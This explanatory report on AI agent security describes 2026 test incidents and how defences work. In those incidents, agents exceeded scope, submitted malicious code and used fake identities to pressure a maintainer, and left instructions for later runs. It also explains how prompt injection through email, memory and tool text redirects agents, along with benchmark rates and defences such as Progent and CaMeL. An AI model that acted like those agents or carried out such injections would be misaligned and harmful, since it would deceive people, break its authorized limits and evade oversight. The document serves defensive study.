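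AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks in 122 runs, with the developers' classifiers switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

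The instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack and named some systems as out of bounds. They did not explain how the agents could use the internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its account of the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for about three days, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

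When an agent needs access to do its job, the control has to govern what it does with that access. An agent that needs to download tools could have permission to fetch files from listed sites but not to post messages or submit code. AISI is building finer network controls like this, along with live monitoring that can block an action. A list of approved sites would not have been enough in the Medicare case, because the portal was a sensible place to look for health statistics. A reference monitor would have had to examine the requests themselves and distinguish an ordinary query from an attempt to get around a refusal.

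### What the AISI figures can and cannot predict

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, would give the statistical uncertainty. With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which comes to 9.5% plus or minus 5.0 percentage points, or roughly 4.5% to 14%. The overall rate also hides large differences between models. AISI attributes two actions to a single GPT-5.6 Sol run and all the others to Mythos 5, which gives the following breakdown.

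| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs therefore provide less information than 10 independent runs would, and these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

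Even an exact rate would apply only to AISI's test, because companies do not normally give an agent a hacking challenge, open internet access and no classifiers together. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production scaffold and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. At Anthropic, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. This count is not directly comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic counted only break-ins while AISI also counted attempts, but the size of the gap shows how much the rate depends on the conditions. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a customer's agent will exceed its limits.

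Model rankings also vary between tests. In earlier AISI cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a prohibited or out-of-scope action in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Sol, are also mixed. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while Sol did so 48% of the time. But in independent evaluations, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security vendor's blog post that draws on OpenAI's documentation for the model.

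### Ordinary mistakes and capable agents

Commentators have read the incidents either as a warning about capable agents or as a failure of ordinary security engineering. There were clear engineering failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stress the warnings OpenAI missed. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential, and staff let a suspicious run continue. Anthropic and Irregular did not check whether their test machines could reach the internet. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated".

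An investigator who worked on METR's report took the other view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, shared them and recovered after OpenAI closed their first route, without a human attacker directing them. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a third view, the suspicion that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and a government institute reported similar behaviour in its own tests.

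The facts support the engineering explanation of what would have stopped the incidents. Ending the suspicious run on 27 June and keeping the evaluations closed would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Testing the network connection would have exposed the fault in Anthropic's environment, and live monitoring could have ended AISI's incident sooner. All of these measures were available. The Medicare case is less clear, because it is harder to build a monitor that can recognize an improper request to a legitimate website.

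But the same mistakes would have mattered much less with weaker agents, because an open connection does little harm if the agent never looks for a way out. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The incidents are therefore also evidence that agents can now find and exploit gaps that used to be tolerable. Anthropic saw no sign that the agents had aims of their own, and AISI attributes the behaviour to agents pursuing their assigned task.

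It is also unclear how common such incidents are. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Most of what outsiders know comes from developers searching their own records. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

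## How material an agent reads can redirect it

In the incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their limits while pursuing tasks their developers had set. Outsiders can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, which works through text the agent reads and requires neither its passwords nor access to its code. Researchers call the injection indirect when the planted text arrives in an email, a webpage or a tool's output, and direct when a user types it to override the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is different because the user wants the model to break its own rules, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect injection.

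### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. Everything the scaffold sends, from the developer's instructions to the supplier's email, reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Labels mark where the email begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only through training.

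The agent can use the price in the email only if the email influences the model's output. The email may also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to quote a reference number with the payment. A request to send the supplier a copy of every contract has the same grammatical form. The model has to determine from context which request serves the clerk, and an attacker tries to mislead it by disguising the malicious request, perhaps as a message from an administrator, a step the task requires, or the model's own earlier reasoning.

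### Where planted text gets in

An attacker can redirect an agent through a product review, a comment or an advertisement on a page it reads, without controlling the whole website. Email is even easier to use, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

Documents include contracts, code files and the notes that programmers attach to a project. If a company's search tool indexes a planted document, the text can reach any agent whose query retrieves it. According to Dehghantanha, a few such documents are enough to steer a system's answers.

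Images can also carry instructions. Some agents operate a browser by looking at screenshots, so they read the words in banner advertisements. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an AI model it trained to attack other models, describes test documents that keep all the figures the user needs and add an instruction in the margin. A filter that inspects only text would miss instructions contained in images.

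The provider of a tool writes a short description of what the tool does and when to use it. The agent receives this description before it has called any tool, and is supposed to follow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the Model Context Protocol and the add-on "skills" for some agents depend on agents following such text, although an agent can do little to check where an instruction came from.

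Planted instructions last longest in an agent's memory. An instruction on a webpage works only while the page is in the model's input, but the scaffold supplies a stored note again in later tasks, when it looks like something the user once wanted. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents whose memory files contained planted rules. Claude Opus 4.7 found a rule to always recommend a certain credit card, refused to follow it and warned the user, but it left the user to delete the rule, which stayed in the file for later sessions. Asking first is reasonable, since an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious may delete genuine preferences, but the model then has to recognize the rule again in every later session.

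### The ChatGPT memory flaw

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that a security researcher, J. Rehberger, described in 2024. The attacker hid an instruction in a document or website that the user had ChatGPT read. This planted a lasting note in "Memories", the feature that stores the user's preferences. After that single exposure, the app sent the text of all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server in requests for an image too small or faint to see.

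The paper's text identifies three security principles that ChatGPT violated. The first is tamper resistance, which requires that outsiders cannot alter the trusted computing base. ChatGPT treated its memories as a trusted source, so outside content should never have been able to write to them. The second is least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request required it. The third is secure information flow, because private conversations could pass from a trusted store to an untrusted server. The paper's summary table marks only tamper resistance and information flow, perhaps because the categories overlap.

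If the app had refused to store outside text, the attacker could have influenced only one conversation. Restricting outgoing requests would have left the false memory in place but kept the conversations private. Neither fix requires the model to recognize an attack, but each needs a policy that fits the task, because a user may well ask ChatGPT to remember something from a document or to fetch an image from an unfamiliar site.

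### Processors and databases

Older computer systems also mixed instructions with data, and engineers found ways to separate them. Attackers used to send a program more data than it had room for, so that the excess spilled into memory and the processor ran it as code. Modern processors let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Incoming data goes into writable memory, where the processor will not execute it.

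Databases had a similar problem when programs assembled commands from text. If a program pasted a customer's name into a command, a "name" containing database code could change what the command did. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the command with a blank in place of the name, and the database sets the command's structure. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so nothing the customer types can change that structure.

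These methods have gaps. Attackers got around the processor's protection by combining pieces of code already in executable memory. But the methods permanently blocked the simplest attacks, and nobody has done the same for language models.

Material an agent reads can redirect it for two reasons. First, the model has no separate region for data, since everything it reads goes into the same sequence and the same calculation. Second, people want an agent to follow instructions it finds. For example, an agent that has to use an unfamiliar service reads and follows the documentation. If it refused every instruction it found, its user would have to supply them all in advance.

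Web browsers are a closer comparison because they also run code they have just received. But a browser can identify the address a script came from and confine the script to part of a page. Agents usually can't reliably tell where an instruction came from, and the model's training limits what the instruction can do only with some probability. Processors can also enforce rules about which piece of code may run next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no equivalent rule for deciding which newly found instructions an agent should follow.

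### Defences inside and around the model

The main defence is to train models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above anything a tool returns. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

OpenAI trains this behaviour partly by having one model attack another. In each round, the training software picks an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red, the attacking model, tries out drafts on the defending model and submits one. The software rejects any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task, so it gains little by refusing everything. Wallace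 and colleagues used about as much computing power for this as for the later training stages of recent GPT-5 models, and added the resulting attacks to the training of GPT-5.6.

Subtler attacks can still succeed after such training. *SecPO* (2026) used a similar method on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, and reduced attack success by an order of magnitude. In one set of tests, 140 attacks still succeeded, and in 75 of them the agent also completed the user's task. A user who sees the task completed has little reason to check what else the agent did.

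A simpler defence is for the scaffold to use delimiters to mark which text to trust, a technique called spotlighting, or to repeat the user's request after the outside material. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search program that revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

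An input classifier is a separate program, often another model, that scans incoming material for planted instructions. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A classifier can block known attacks before the agent reads them, but it must also let through the supplier's request for a reference number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers adapted to detectors, and other work in which they got past a model and its guard together.

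Caution can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. In *Conartist* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.67% of its tasks, and none under some of the more blatant attacks. The planted text did not redirect the agent, but it stopped the work, which Saltzer and Schroeder would also have counted as a security violation, an unauthorized denial of use.

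### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test is a competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm, with developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an edition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Participants knew which harmful action they had to cause, could see how the agent responded, and could revise their text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also left the harmful action out of its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

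Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

For newer models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a Gray Swan benchmark's results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with an original attack and then with up to 64 attempts to revise it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents share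 notes while searching for working attacks in 100 scenarios.

| Test and model | Did attackers adapt? | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security: Claude Opus 5 | Unclear | 1 | 0.2% |
| Same benchmark: Claude Opus 5 | Unclear | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Same benchmark: GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| TechRepublic: GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | Yes | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
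| *BrowseSafe++*: Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 1 | 2.05% |
| Same tasks: Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | Up to 64 | 30.66% |
| Kurakin and colleagues: Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Up to 150 | 13% |
| Same scenarios: Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Up to 320 | 34% |

The rows do not rank the models, because the tasks, the attackers and the definition of success all differ. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and deliberately chose harmless goals for the attacks. In one scenario, the attacker had to trick an agent that was booking a tutoring session into recording health readings. This tests whether a model obeys planted text when the request contains nothing dangerous for it to recognise, and a model that obeys might still refuse to make a bank transfer. Some other results suggest the same. On *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attackers got Sonnet 5 to give a false or manipulated answer in 40.57%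 of cases, but to change something in an application in only 7.90%.

The type of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts to redirect it in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

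Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. In an earlier Gray Swan test of strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, the failure rate after *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*, or 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. A developer therefore learns more from the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds than from the average success rate over all attempts.

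### Whether robust models can suffice

Some people expect robust models, which planted text rarely redirects, to be enough protection, and they can point to fast progress. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6 and, after correcting a grading error, found that none worked. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent and found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

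Models also have an advantage over fixed rules, because they can take the meaning of a message into account. System-level controls take engineering time to build and can stop an agent from doing useful work. If a model could make the right judgement nearly every time, many companies would gladly do without those controls.

But replayed attacks are a weak test, since they show only that a model resists what earlier attackers thought of. Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes the scenarios were a random sample, and attackers do not choose theirs at random.

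The opposing view is that persistent attackers will always succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. New defences for image classifiers had also kept failing once someone designed an attack for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that attackers will keep defeating every defence that relies on a model to separate instructions from data. It adds that natural language is ambiguous about what a user has authorized, and that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour.

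Limiting the number of attempts works poorly against persistent attackers if they can practise elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, and the attack it developed there then worked on the real machine. Attacks that beat one model can also beat others. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models.

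Stronger models make stronger attackers as well as stronger defenders. In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers built on three weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but attackers built on Argon itself did so in 13% of scenarios. Setting each model against itself gives a rough idea of whether attack or defence is ahead. The attackers' success rates were 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Defence improved relative to attack overall, though not steadily, which counts against the most pessimistic view. However, an attacker can use a newer model than the one the victim has deployed.

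The evidence supports using robust training to make attacks rarer and harder, but not relying on it alone to protect a payment system. Nobody has proved the conjecture that attackers will always succeed, and a much better model might refute it. For now, even the developers with the best results do not guarantee security. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved", and Kurakin and colleagues recommend further layers of defence outside the model. A 0.2% failure rate may be safe enough for an agent that summarizes public news, but it is too high for one that can empty an account if an attacker can keep sending invoices.

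### What separation would have to mean

Proving that a model separates instructions from data would first require a definition of separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as open questions how to define separation and whether anyone could build a capable model that provably satisfies the definition.

Let *u* be the instructions from the developer and user, *d* the outside material, and *A*(*u*, *d*) the sequence of tool calls the agent makes. A very strict definition would require *A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, *d′*) for any two versions of the outside material, *d* and *d′*. Planted text could then never change the agent's actions, but the agent would be useless for any task that depends on what it reads, such as paying the amount shown on an invoice.

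A looser definition would let *d* change the values in a tool call but not the choice or order of tools. The agent could then copy the price into a draft, and an email could not make it send out a contract if the task involved no sending. But the agent could not ask the purchasing department about a late delivery unless someone had planned for that question. Allowing every change that the user would have approved would solve this problem, but nobody can list all those changes in advance. Since a model's output is partly random, any of these definitions would have to compare probabilities instead of single sequences.

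The common informal definition is that a model should not follow any instruction in text labelled as data, but this would forbid an agent from reading a manual and doing what it says. Tests can avoid this problem by using attack goals unrelated to the task, as Kurakin and colleagues did, so that obeying is always wrong. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to such goals. In one of the attacks that still worked in *SecPO*, a project's documentation described an extra programming step as required, and the agent carried it out along with its assigned repair. Genuine project documentation often contains required steps too.

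Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop some attacks. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to copy the account number from an invoice, but the invoice is forged and lists the wrong number. The invoice contains no instruction for the agent to ignore, and the agent does what the clerk asked when it copies the number.

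## Limiting what an agent may do and where data may go

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take. For example, a payment system that accepts only accounts in the company's supplier register will refuse a transfer to an attacker's account, even if the agent has accepted a forged invoice as real. Information-flow control limits where data can go after the agent has read it, by labelling the data and checking the labels. Both methods work outside the model and block some legitimate work along with the attacks.

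### One request through the reference monitor

Suppose an administrator adds a deadline to the supplier's payment policy for June. Payments must still go to the registered account and total no more than 4,800 euros for the month, but the request must now arrive before 17:00 on 5 June. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

On 3 June the agent proposes a call to the payment tool, giving the account number and the sum of 4,800 euros. The scaffold passes this to the monitor instead of the bank. The monitor looks up the rules for the payment tool and takes the date, the registered account and the month's earlier payments from the company's records, never from the agent. All the conditions hold, so the monitor allows the call and the bank makes the transfer. Now suppose the invoice had arrived late and the agent had made the same request on 8 June.

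| | Request on 3 June | Same request on 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient is the registered account | Yes | Yes |
| At most 4,800 euros this month | Yes | Yes |
| Before 17:00 on 5 June | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allow | Block |
| Execution | The bank transfers the money | None |
| Log entry | The request, the rule and the bank's confirmation | The request and the condition that failed |

The clerk wants both payments made, including the one refused because the time limit had passed. The limit prevents an attacker from using an old permission months later, but the monitor can't distinguish this innocent delay from an attack. Someone with the authority to change the policy has to extend the deadline.

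Many agents hold far more authority than this. Goel (2026) explains in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that an agent running on a cloud server often inherits the server's passwords, network access and system privileges, even if nobody meant to grant them. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and a task that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent used the command line, a much more powerful tool. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate (the 95% interval is 17% to 69%), but a developer who knows beforehand that a task doesn't need the command line can prevent this by leaving it off the list of tools.

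### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions once and show them to the user at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with agents, whose users describe each task in ordinary language and often change it along the way. An agent might book a flight in the morning and pay an invoice in the afternoon. If its permissions cover both tasks, instructions planted in a hotel review can get it to misuse the payment tool.

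Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user can specify the action and all its details ("pay 4,800 euros to this account"), specify the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the attached invoice"), or leave even the action open ("deal with the supplier's email"). Attacks succeeded much more often on tasks that left the action open. On those tasks, the permissions the agent needs depend on text it hasn't read yet, such as the supplier's email. Ma and colleagues think people mostly give agents the less precise kinds of task, because they use agents to avoid handling the details themselves.

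Rules also have to be translated into terms that software can enforce. A company might forbid revealing one supplier's prices to another, but an operating system can detect only that a program has opened a file and then a network connection. Whoever writes the policy has to identify every file, command and address the rule covers. The developers of Claude Code, a programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that they overlooked a common network-testing command, and planted instructions could make the agent use it to leak secret keys.

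The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted frameworks for managing and auditing what agents do to outside systems, with permissions fine-grained enough that a policy could govern them. Such a framework would have to produce a new policy for every task and revise it while the agent works.

### From an instruction to a formal policy

A second language model could read the clerk's instruction and judge each request as it comes, but planted text could mislead that model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using software to translate the instruction into a formal policy, which an ordinary program then enforces. The translation has to be correct, and the paper's standard for this is mutual entailment. Let *N* be the instruction in natural language and *P* the formal policy. For every state *s* that the system can reach and every action *a*,

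*N* authorizes *a* in *s* if and only if *P* allows *a* in *s*.

Where the two disagree, either *P* allows something the clerk would have refused, or it blocks something the clerk wanted.

This is much stricter than passing a test. Suppose the contract price is 4,800 euros and the translation mistakenly sets the limit at 5,000. If every past invoice was for 4,800, *N* and *P* agree on all of them, and nobody notices the mistake until someone bills 4,950.

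Suppose the clerk writes, "Pay the June invoice, but only for parts that have arrived." Before anyone can compare this instruction with a policy, someone has to decide what "arrived" refers to in the company's systems, which is known as the problem of grounding. It could refer to a signed delivery note, an entry in the warehouse database or a message from the purchasing department's agent. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" are harder to ground because their meaning depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express.

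Even when every term is grounded, the translation is hard to check because the sentence is ambiguous. If half the parts have arrived, the clerk may want the agent to pay half the invoice or to hold all of it. An automatic check cannot establish for certain which is meant, so it can only be right with some probability. If the clerk filled in a form with fixed fields instead, the check would be more reliable, but the clerk would lose some of the freedom that made the agent attractive.

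The third problem is synthesis, or producing the policy. A sound method would limit how far *P* can depart from *N* and could refine *P* as the task develops. Existing systems usually have a language model write the policy and do not validate the result.

Unverified policies can still help substantially. In one simple defence, a model reads the task and chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the scaffold removes the others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated this defence's results from the published logs of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which testers plant instructions. On 76 tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the tool filter, compared with 40.2% when the scaffold only marked outside text with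 delimiters. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks with the filter, about the same as the 67.1% it completed with no defence.

### Progent

A tool filter is set once and doesn't check the arguments of a call, so an agent that may send email can send it to anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules that also cover arguments, and revise them during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. A monitor checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an explanation of the refusal and can look for another way to finish the task.

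In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model therefore proposes permission to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this request misleads the model, the model will propose permission to send email.

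Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether each proposal would add permissions. The solver looks for any tool call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If there is none, as with the limit on Slack recipients, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it is an expansion and waits for approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if planted text has misled the model that writes the policy.

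The solver can show that an update would expand the agent's permissions, but not whether the expansion should be allowed. The agent reads both Alice's list and the planted email as text, and both lead to a request for more permissions. Progent leaves the decision to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting such as "deny everything". In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a human approver would have had few to consider.

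Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with a setting that approved every expansion of permissions, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated tasks, Progent cut the rate to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% for the undefended agent. Task completion stayed about the same on both. The guarantee that permissions only shrink contributed nothing to these results, because the setting never refused an expansion. The results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote narrow policies and that the planted text rarely led it to add the permissions the attacker needed.

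On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the initial policy was left unchanged, and 0% succeeded when a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the 0% figure depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never grant unrestricted payments and would reject any malicious address, and real reviewers may be less careful.

### Labels that follow the data

Progent can decide whether an agent may read a calendar and whom it may email, but it doesn't track whether the calendar's contents end up in the email. Information-flow control does this with labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two in most of their examples, "secret" and "untrusted", and a piece of data can carry one, both or neither. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result carries the union of their labels:

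*L*(output) = *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *n*).

The inputs to a line of ordinary code are the few variables it uses, but everything in a language model's context counts as input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a time for lunch with Dana, a client, choose a restaurant and email her the details. The company's email rules forbid sending secret data to anyone outside the company. They also forbid the agent from sending any message labeled "untrusted", because outside text may have determined its contents or recipients.

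| Step | Label of the new item | Label of everything in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | None | None |
| The agent reads the private calendar | Secret | Secret |
| The agent reads an unknown restaurant's web page | Untrusted | Secret and untrusted |
| The agent tries to email Dana | Secret and untrusted | The monitor blocks the email |

The agent has permission to read the calendar, open web pages and write to Dana, so a monitor that checked each action separately would allow all of them. The labels let the monitor detect the combination, which is risky because the web page could have told the agent to copy the user's appointments into the message. The monitor cannot determine whether this happened.

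Even if the blocked message said only "Thursday, 12:30, at the Corner Café", sending it would break the rules, because the time comes from the calendar and the place from the web page. Reading the page before the calendar would make no difference, since the union doesn't depend on the order.

### Label explosion, and exceptions to the rules

Labels accumulate as an agent works. If the agent saves a note about the lunch, the note carries both labels into every later task in which the scaffold loads it. Once the payment agent with 12 sources had read one item from each, all its later output would carry 12 labels. When every item has every label, the monitor can no longer distinguish a harmless message from a leak, a problem called label explosion. The company must then either block almost everything or ignore the labels.

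*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests research on labels that state how much information an output contains about a source, rather than only naming the source. It also suggests removing an input to see whether the agent acts differently, or tracing the input's influence inside the model. In the lunch example, the scaffold could run the agent again without the web page and check whether it still writes only to Dana. But each source would need a separate run, or several, since the model's output is partly random. The test could also miss two sources that have an effect only together.

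Labeling data in smaller units would also help. A scaffold could label each message separately, or label web text by the site it came from. But once the model has read several items together, its output still carries all their labels.

For now, people make exceptions, and Dana's email needs two kinds. Declassification releases specified secret information. For example, the company might let the agent tell clients when an employee is free but not whom the employee is meeting. Endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, for instance after the user has confirmed the restaurant's name and address.

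Attackers can also exploit exceptions, so it matters how narrow each one is and who can grant it. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, a developer has to write each endorsement explicitly, where an auditor can find it. They also proved that removing the "untrusted" label leaves the protection of secrets intact. FIDES, another information-flow system for agents, has an optional setting that lets short values such as "yes" and "no" through because they can do little harm. Garby and colleagues object that on any given run nobody can tell whether such a value is an intended exception or a leak. A digital signature can help someone decide what to endorse, but it proves only who wrote a document, not that the document is correct.

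### CaMeL

Label explosion is worst when one model reads everything and also decides what to do. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and never sees outside data, while the other reads outside data but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together, which the payment task can illustrate.

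The planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the supplier's latest invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the contract price and, if the two match, drafts a payment to the registered account. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. To extract the amount, it gives the email to the other model, called the quarantined model, which returns a number. The interpreter stores this number as a variable, records where it came from, and never passes it to the planning model.

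Before each tool call, the interpreter uses the recorded origins of the arguments to check them against a policy. The draft payment combines an account number from the company's register with an amount from an email, and the policy can treat the two differently. CaMeL reduces label explosion because it labels separate variables instead of one large context. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that alters a recipient's address. The quarantined model may return the false address, but the policy check can still stop private data from going there.

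If the supplier's email asks for a copy of every contract, the request doesn't change the program, because the planning model finished writing it before anyone opened the email. The email can still determine which part of the program runs, for instance by stating an amount that doesn't match the contract, but it can't add a step.

Because the planning model writes the whole program before it receives any tool output, it must be given the exact format of every tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions, which they regard as a small job that developers do once. CaMeL was also much slower in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests than defences that only filter or mark the text.

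Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels could fail to track some secrets, and noted that nobody had proved the system sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python code, which is hard to analyse before it runs, and suggests using a special-purpose language with the labels built in.

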